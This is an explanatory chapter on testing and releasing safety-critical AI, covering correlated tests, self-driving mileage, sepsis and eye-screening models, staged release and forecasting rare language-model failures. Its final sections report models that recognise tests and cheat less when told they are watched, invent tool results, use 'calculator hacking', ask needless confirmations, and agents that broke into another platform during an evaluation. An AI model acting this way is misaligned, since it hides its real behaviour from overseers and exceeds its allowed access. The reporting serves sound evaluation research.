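Suppose the team tests 3,000 cases, taking 100 from each of 30 wards. Let *m* be the number of cases per ward, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two patients on the same ward, where 0 means that sharing a ward makes no difference and 1 means that their results always match. Compared with independent cases, the variance of the average result is larger by a factor called the design effect:

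design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For test cases in groups of 100, with a correlation of only 0.05 within each group, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Dividing 3,000 by 5.95 shows that the 3,000 cases give about as much information as 500 independent ones. If none of the 3,000 failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be roughly 0.6% instead of 0.1%. The adjustment is approximate for rare failures, because the formula describes the spread of averages.

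Adding more patients from the same 30 wards would hardly help. Doubling the number to 200 per ward would raise the effective total only from 504 to 548, and no number of patients per ward could raise it above 600. Spreading the original 3,000 cases over 300 wards, with ten from each, would raise it to about 2,070.

The same problem arises when developers of language models enlarge a small test set by rewording its questions. If a team writes 50 questions and makes 20 versions of each, it has 1,000 questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same question, these would provide about as much information as 95 independent questions.

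A team can estimate the correlation between test outcomes from earlier results, but not from a test without failures, because every case has the same outcome. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what an assessor can conclude from such a test. It lists several reasons why software failures cluster. Difficult inputs often arrive one after another, as when a car drives into bad weather. A first failure can also corrupt memory and make the next failure more likely.

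In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every success increases confidence. If the assessor has some doubt about this, and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with the evidence, confidence rises at first and then falls as the successes accumulate. After enough successes, the most likely explanation may be that the test cases were all easy, or that the program checking the results was missing failures. A few failures can therefore leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they show that the test can detect failures.

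The results are better for software simple enough to have no faults at all. If θ is the prior probability that the software is free of faults and φ is the prior probability that the tests are positively correlated, confidence in a very low failure rate approaches but never exceeds about

θ/(θ + φ)

Salako and Zhao set θ to 70% in an example about a nuclear reactor's protection system. If there is a 10% chance that the tests are correlated, confidence cannot pass 87.5%, however many tests the assessor runs. To reach 95%, the assessor would first have to reduce that chance below about 4%.

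A different kind of test can remove such a doubt, but more cases of the same kind cannot. The hospital team could deliberately send some results with the wrong patient's number to see whether its checking program detects the errors. It could also make sure the cases include nights, transfers between wards and patients with similar names.

### The 275 million miles

Cars show how quickly the numbers grow when the failure is a death. In 2013, people in the United States drove nearly three trillion miles, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. They used the exact form of the rule of three,

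*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*)

where *C* is the confidence required and *R* is the probability of completing a mile without a death. For 95% confidence, the answer is 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

Even that would establish only an upper limit on the death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. About 96 people would die over that distance if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer at all would take about 5 billion miles.

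These calculations treat each mile as independent, assume that the car does not change, and cover only deaths. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no worse than human drivers'. Kalra and Paddock still conclude that developers cannot establish safety before release by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries, because real cars will have some crashes during testing.

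Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost that far. The company, which runs self-driving taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. This is far stronger evidence than any company had in 2016, but Waymo collected it after release, and only on urban roads it had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). A company deciding whether to release its first car could not have waited for these figures and would have needed other grounds for confidence.

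### Counting what the company already knows

A developer may have good reasons to think that a system is safe before its first road test. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses those reasons as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. An assessor might have evidence for being 90% confident that the rate is below a certain figure, but none for the exact shape of the distribution on either side of that figure. When a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion can depend heavily on that shape.

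Conservative Bayesian inference avoids having to choose a single prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for the probability θ that the system has met a stated engineering goal ε, and for a lower bound on the failure rate. Infinitely many priors fit those statements, so the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test and reports that level of confidence.

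For a test with no failures, the worst case is simple. It places all of the assessor's confidence exactly at the goal, and all of the doubt at a rate just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. The resulting confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose a car company aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and before road testing it is 90% confident that it has succeeded, which means odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the company needs odds of 19 to 1, so testing only has to slightly more than double the odds. This takes 69 million miles without a death. A company that starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

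The last column of the table applies the same formula to the hospital tool's mixed-up records. The limit is 1 in 10,000 and the engineering goal is 1 in a million.

| Prior confidence that the system meets its goal | Miles without a death | Hospital cases without a mix-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 52,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 30,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |

If the prior probability of success is 50%, the required test length is almost the same as under the rule of three. Prior evidence therefore shortens the test only if it makes success more likely than not, and a company with serious doubts needs a longer test.

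Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for the prior figure. One is how often similar systems that passed the same checks later proved as safe as intended. Another is simulated driving without failures. They put most weight on separate safety subsystems, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can build these without machine learning and check them by conventional methods. The hospital tool's identity check is a good candidate because it is short, ordinary code that compares two patient numbers. The model that produces the risk score is not, because nobody can inspect it in the same way.

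The method cannot show that the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues say more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs about self-driving cars. A company that wants to release its product has a reason to choose a high number, since in this example choosing 90% instead of 10% cuts the length of the test by a factor of seven. An independent assessor should therefore see the evidence for the figure.

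Testing also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal. If the assessor's only prior belief is that the failure rate is probably no higher than 1 in a million, no number of tests without a failure will justify any confidence that the rate is as low as 1 in 2 million, because the belief is consistent with a rate of exactly 1 in a million.

The advantage of strong prior evidence disappears if failures occur. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a fleet with 43 deaths would need to drive for 95% confidence that its death rate is 20% below that of human drivers. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats every rate as equally likely beforehand gives 6.4 billion miles, but the conservative method gives 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

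### The worst case depends on the claim

An assessor cannot safely reuse the most cautious assumptions for one claim when assessing another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst case for the claim that the system will handle its next *m* cases without any failure. A hospital may care more about this claim than about a failure rate.

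The hospital tool has handled 7,500 cases without a mix-up, and prior confidence in its goal was 90%. The most damaging possibility for the claim that mix-ups are rarer than 1 in 10,000 is a rate just above 1 in 10,000. For the claim that the next 100,000 patients will pass without a mix-up, it is a rate of about 1 in 35,000, because a tool with that rate would probably have passed the test and would still be very likely to mix up at least one of those patients' records.

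On these assumptions, the company can claim only an 83% chance that the next 100,000 patients will pass without a mix-up. If it mistakenly reused the first worst case, it would get 86%. The error is small here, but it makes the tool look safer than the evidence supports. A tool can therefore meet its 95% target and still have up to a one-in-six chance of a mix-up in the first 100,000 patients.

### When the system changes

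A test result applies to the version that the team tested. Suppose case 200 of 300 reveals a mix-up, and an engineer fixes the cause. Running the same 300 cases again will probably give a clean result, but the engineer now knows what is in them, so the team needs 300 new cases to claim a limit of 1% for the repaired tool. Retraining the model is an even larger change, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained in the same way can fail on different patients. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out a similar problem for self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. If a test car kills somebody, the company will have to redesign it, and the redesign may make the miles already driven irrelevant.

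In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence still counts after a small update, since discarding all of it each time would be wasteful. Their example starts with a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support the claim above. The company then releases a new version that it believes is at least as safe as the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Equivalent for the hospital tool |
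|---|---|---|
| Certain | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 2,000 cases |
| 80% | 170 million | 19,000 cases |

At 80%, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the company was 90% confident that the old version met a very strict goal but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. If engineers could justify the original 90% confidence for the new version directly, it would need only 69 million miles. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged system to a new place, so results from the original two hospitals count towards a third only as far as the company can show that the third is no more difficult.

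A history of improvement is not enough to justify that belief. Developers of self-driving cars record how often a human driver takes over, and this has become less frequent over the years. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the trend as a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger and sometimes miss real danger, and they may pay less attention as the car improves. A trend across many updates also does not show that the latest one was an improvement. If that update made the car more dangerous, a forecast based on the trend would underestimate the risk until the failures began.

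### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and the public may then send it billions a day. If a model gives 1,000 answers without a failure, this shows only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would allow 3,000 failures in a million answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from each query by measuring how close it came to producing a failure.

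Because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, the same query can get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate *p* for every test query. The developer can sample many answers and count the bad ones, or use the model's own word probabilities to calculate how likely it is to give one particular bad answer.
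2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Let *Q* be the score that only one query in *n* reaches, and fit the straight line log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, read off *Q*, and convert it back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line.

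For example, a model that answers patients' messages might recommend a dangerous dose. If, in a test of 1,000 messages, the worst message in a hundred has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing such an answer and the worst in a thousand has a 1 in 1,000 chance, −log *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On the fitted line, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of messages. After two more increases it is 3.9, so the worst message in 100,000 would have about a 2% chance of producing a dangerous answer, even though the developer might never have seen one in testing.

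Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among all the queries, which can be high even when each query looks safe. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Researchers tested a forecasting method on Anthropic models from 2024, using queries that sought dangerous information. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit that information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was larger, about a factor of 50, because some forecasts missed by far more.

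For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. That baseline underestimated the risk in 72% of forecasts, while the new method did so in 34%. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, because they could lead a developer to release a model that is not ready. The difference was much greater when the researchers forecast how many queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability. The new method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the baseline by a factor of 2,000 or more.

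Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer, but a model can express the same harmful advice in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale word. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would produce that word in more than half of its answers. This version is more realistic but takes a lot of computation, since it required at least a million answers. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, though a model's choice on such a question may not match what it would do in practice.

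A forecast that is right to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look for problems or whether to delay a release, but it is a weak basis for an acceptance criterion such as "fewer than one dangerous answer in a million", unless the forecast is far below the limit. The line is also based on only ten points, so a different sample of queries could give a noticeably different slope, and the method does not yet produce error bars. The largest deployments in the study had at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight over that range.

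The method also needs a system whose answers to the same input vary. The hospital tool always gives the same score for the same record, so each patient's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1 and there is no line to fit. Its developers would need another measure of a near miss, such as how far a deteriorating patient's score was above the alert threshold, and would have to check that it predicts real misses.

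Above all, the forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. If doctors wrote the 1,000 test messages, developers might learn little from the results about messages from frightened parents. The researchers suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial. A developer can also replay old conversations through the new model, which is called deployment simulation. Neither approach reliably predicts misuse, because people who want to misuse the model change their queries when it refuses.

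## Testing under the conditions of real use

Some entries in the company's register, such as how quickly nurses respond to an alert, need a trial on live wards. The company can work up to this in steps, each closer to ordinary use than the last. The risk to patients grows with each step, so the company should set the conditions for stopping before each one begins. The limits below are invented, like those in the register.

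| Step | What it can show | What harm it risks | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: the team runs the tool on a new hospital's past records | Whether the tool still finds the right patients there | Loss of privacy | The tool catches fewer than 75% of deteriorating patients |
| Silent trial: the tool scores live patients, but nobody sees or acts on the scores | Late or missing data, and how many alerts each ward would get | Little, though staff could have helped some of the patients it flagged | A blood result reaches the wrong patient's record |
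| Supervised use: nurses on a few wards see the alerts while extra staff watch for problems | How nurses respond, and whether they neglect other work | Nurses may trust the tool too much, or lose time to false alerts | On-time routine checks drop by more than two percentage points on any ward |
| Staged release: one hospital starts using the tool, then a few more | Rarer failures, and whether patients do better | Everyone at the hospitals already using it is exposed | Any of the limits above is crossed, or a patient suffers serious harm that the tool may have caused |

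Stopping a trial gets harder at each step. The team can end a silent trial without anyone on the ward noticing. Once nurses have given up their old warning chart, switching off the tool leaves them without either, so the hospital needs to keep the chart and make sure new staff can use it.

### What changes at a new hospital

At the original two hospitals, 5% of patients deteriorated, the tool caught 80% of them, and about three in ten alerts were correct. Suppose the third hospital is smaller and sends its sickest patients elsewhere, so only 2% of its patients deteriorate. Because its laboratory is slow, the tool catches only 60% of them. The tool still wrongly flags 10% of the patients who don't deteriorate.

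| Per 1,000 patients | Original hospitals | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 50 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 12 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 8 |
| False alerts | 95 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 11% |

About one alert in nine is now correct. A manager could easily overlook the change, because total alerts have fallen from 135 to 110 and the tool misses two fewer patients.

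If *d* is the share of patients who deteriorate, *s* the share of those that the tool catches, and *f* the share of other patients that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are right = *sd* / [*sd* + *f*(1 − *d*)]

The formula shows how much each change matters. If the tool still caught 80% of deteriorating patients at the third hospital, 14% of its alerts would be right. If it caught 60% but 5% of patients deteriorated, 24% would be right. Most of the drop therefore comes from the hospital's patients being healthier, and speeding up the laboratory would not fix it. The company could raise the score at which the tool sends an alert, but the tool would then miss more patients.

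### Silent trials

A silent trial lets the company measure these figures before nurses receive any alerts, though some figures take more patients to measure than others. After 1,000 patients at the third hospital, the team would have 110 alerts, 12 of them correct, and could be fairly sure that the true share of correct alerts was between 5% and 17%. That is enough to know that the alerts are much less reliable than at the original hospitals. But only 20 patients would have deteriorated, so the share of deteriorating patients that the tool catches could be anywhere from about 38% to 82%. The team would need about 2,150 patients to establish that a tool catching 60% falls short of the 75% limit.

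*The Silent Trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent trial, in which no doctor relied on its predictions. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format differed from those in the development data. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

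A silent trial is also the last chance to measure the tool's accuracy before it starts to affect outcomes. If nurses at the third hospital later act on the 12 correct alerts and prevent four transfers to intensive care, the records will show only eight correct alerts and 102 false ones. The tool will seem to have caught half the deteriorating patients instead of 60%, because the four patients it helped will no longer be counted among them.

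A silent trial also creates an ethical problem. If the tool flags a patient who then dies, relatives may reasonably ask why nobody looked at the score. The usual justification is that nobody yet knows whether the scores are any good, but that justification weakens as evidence accumulates. The company and the hospital should therefore agree on how long the trial will last and who may see the results before it ends.

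### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays.

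Epic had reported AUROC scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the cut-off they examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients, 7% of the total, whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, so its alerts seldom identified a case that doctors were neglecting.

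Michigan was only one hospital system, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the model have produced scores from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital could not have known where in that range the model would score without testing it on its own patients.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four systems that had all made that adjustment. They suggest that the original may have done badly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. This is the same problem as the hospital tool's reliance on lactate orders.

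To compare the sites, the researchers chose the cut-off at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Hospital system | Visits with sepsis | Cut-off score (0 to 100) | Other patients wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
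| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The cut-offs differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. At Michigan, Emory's cut-off of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. Alerts can also be more useful at a hospital where sepsis is less common. MetroHealth had the lowest share of patients with sepsis, but its alerts were right more often than Michigan's because the model wrongly flagged far fewer of its other patients.

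These figures leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises disregarding the model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

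The study also included a silent run of the original version, which kept scoring the same patients without sending alerts after each system switched to version 2. At the same 60% detection rate, 7% to 14% of the original's alerts would have been correct, compared with 13% to 26% for version 2. The comparison is fair in most respects because both versions scored the same patients. However, version 2's live alerts may have prompted doctors to take cultures and give antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those actions. An alert could therefore help create the case it predicted, which would favour version 2. This effect was probably small, because the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its past level at every site.

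Version 2 is clearly better, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether it improved patient outcomes, and they recommend that hospitals test it locally and silence repeat alerts. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The Epic studies measured a model's predictions, but a field study in Thailand looked at what happened to the people around an AI system. Google had developed the system to examine photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In earlier tests it had performed about as well as specialists. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics between November 2018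 and August 2019.

The nurses had previously sent photographs to eye specialists and could wait weeks for an answer. The new system could answer within minutes, but it rejected any photograph too poor to judge. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Most clinics had no room they could fully darken, and many photographs came out dim or blurred. The study protocol sent patients with rejected images to a specialist at another hospital, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. Some patients lost a day's work as a result, and a few nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

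The internet connections caused further delays because the system analysed photographs on a remote computer. At one clinic, the connection failed for two hours, and the number of patients screened that day fell from 200 to 100.

Rejecting bad photographs is a sensible safety rule, but a held-out test on good ones would never have revealed the problems it caused. The flaw was the assumption that the clinics' rooms were suitable for taking good photographs. Someone could have discovered this before the trial began by visiting a few clinics with a camera, without any patients or software.

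The researchers changed the protocol so that specialists would review rejected images before deciding whether a patient needed to travel. The system had made the clinics' work harder even though it was accurate. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues later reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022) that, among 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, the system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, against 85% for the specialists who reviewed the images. The false-alarm rates were almost the same.

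### Supervised use and staged release

At the third hospital, the company would start supervised use on two wards, where nurses would see about eight false alerts for every correct one. An extra nurse on each shift could time the responses to alerts, check that patients without alerts still got their routine visits, and step in if someone was in danger. Uber's test car in Tempe also had an operator supervising it when it struck and killed a pedestrian. Supervision is a safeguard only if the supervisor has time to notice a problem and the authority to act on it.

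People may behave differently while someone is timing them. Nurses who check 95% of flagged patients within 15 minutes during the trial might manage 80% six months later, when the observer has gone and the alerts have become routine. The company could get a more realistic figure by recording response times automatically and continuing the trial until the novelty wears off.

In a staged release, the number of people at each stage determines both what the company can detect and how many people a flaw could hurt. Suppose a model that answers patients' messages recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 messages. There is a 61% chance that this never happens in a first stage of 5,000 messages, and the company would then probably widen access. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and by then it should expect three dangerous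 answers. A rarer failure would take more messages to detect with the same probability, but the expected number of dangerous answers would still be three. A staged release therefore limits the damage from a rare flaw, but the company cannot discover the flaw this way without exposing somebody to it, unless a pharmacist or another safeguard catches the answer first.

Staged release is also harder when harm takes time to appear. If nurses start to neglect routine checks after three months, a company that adds a hospital every month will have the tool in four hospitals before it sees any sign of trouble. Each stage should last at least as long as the slowest harm on the hazard list takes to appear.

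Hospitals that volunteer to use the tool first probably have keen staff and good laboratories, so their results may be better than the rest can expect. The company could instead choose the order at random and compare the hospitals that have the tool with those still waiting. If deaths fell equally in both groups, the tool would not be the reason for the drop.

### Replaying conversations before a language model's release

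Developers of language models can replay past cases on a far larger scale. OpenAI published its method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove details that identify the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
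2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another language model grade the replies for each known kind, and freeze the resulting rates as a forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these took place after the release of the newest model, GPT-5.4, and the researchers used them to check their forecast for that model. Their forecasts for the two models before it were retrospective, and the GPT-5.4 forecast was only partly made before release. They registered one version on 6 March 2026, improved their method after the model came out, and registered a revised version on 20 April, the day before they first looked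 at the real rates.

OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, served as the comparison. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, only four of them from GPT-5.4. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where the test had found no failures in any model and so could not show a change.

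A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Deployment simulation predicted rates more accurately than this assumption for 11 of 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but a test found no statistically significant improvement overall (*p* = 0.66). It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer does not know before release which behaviours those will be. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 behaviours.

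| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

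The method worked best in the first row, where it gave warning that a common fault was about to triple. Its worst miss was in the last row, calculator hacking, where the forecast was off by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast implied that this would become rare, but it became three times as common.

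OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a modest median error, a factor of 1.5. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. The researchers found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its real rates but did not. They estimate that a perfectly realistic simulation would have been wrong by a factor of no more than about 2.5.

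The main forecasts covered only part of OpenAI's traffic. They left out users who do not let the company use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding product Codex, and software that other companies built on the models. Some of the most consequential uses are in those groups. The simulation also produced only one new reply per conversation, so it could not show how a user and the new model would influence each other over an hour.

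Tests can also miss rare events. OpenAI states that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a sample of a million. Forecasts that extrapolate from near misses, such as those of Jones and colleagues, may eventually help, but neither these forecasts nor OpenAI's experiments cover failures that depend on something the old model could not do.

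Agents are harder to simulate because they act on the world. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform during an evaluation. To avoid this risk, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model judging which sessions were real was fooled only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

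Outside researchers cannot see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on public ones in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work as for the others. An outside auditor could use public data to check an ordinary chatbot, but should not rely on it to check an agent.

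### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of deployment simulation is that the model has little reason to think it is being tested. Models can often recognize a test from its prompt, for example because it reads like an exam question or describes an implausibly neat moral dilemma. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each set of conventional tests.

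Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, which developers can look for in a model's chain of thought, the working that it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which the company's o3 model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one phase of training. That phase was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. The researchers think that reasoning about how a task will be graded may simply help the model get high scores.

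The newest models consider whether they are being evaluated much more often than earlier ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, discusses the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

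A model that considers this possibility may still behave as it would anywhere else. The test result is misleading only if the behaviour changes. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and let *a* and *u* be its failure rates when it does and does not. Then

measured failure rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*u*

Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. The measured rate would be 0.2%, so a developer would underestimate the rate in real use by a factor of 25. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would normally be about 1%. If the model recognised all but 12 of those runs as tests, the limit would be about 22%.

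There is some evidence that a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempts a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task.

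Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of being tested affects their behavior. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company judged this awareness to have shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much, and nobody can correct the test results without that information.

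Safety tests can overstate how dangerous a model is as well as understate it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. A model may, for instance, treat a test as being about finishing the task no matter what, and ignore a warning that it would have obeyed in real work.

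A developer can learn more by varying what the model believes than by counting how often it mentions a test. The developer could run the same task with and without a line announcing a test, vary the stated purpose, and report how much the failure rate changes. If the rate stays the same, the result is more trustworthy, although the rate could also stay the same because the model had already recognised the test from other clues.

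Replayed conversations avoid most of the clues that a model is being tested, but they seldom contain the situations that worry developers most, such as an agent finding a way to disable its own monitoring. Testers usually have to invent these situations to study them before release, and a model can more easily recognise an invented emergency as a test than an ordinary request for help with an email.

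## Deciding whether to release

Tests and trials rarely all support the same decision. The hospital tool might do well at five hospitals and badly at a sixth, with trials still to run at the other four. Meanwhile, customers are asking when they can have it. In a release review, named people look at all the evidence together and decide whether to release the system, release it with limits, delay it or abandon it.

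### What the reviewers need

The reviewers begin with the acceptance criteria that the team set before testing. The team should also have decided which criteria are blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release, and which it only tracks. A manager who still wants to release a system that failed a blocking criterion should sign a written exception that gives the reason, because quietly relaxing the criterion would leave no record that anyone took a risk.

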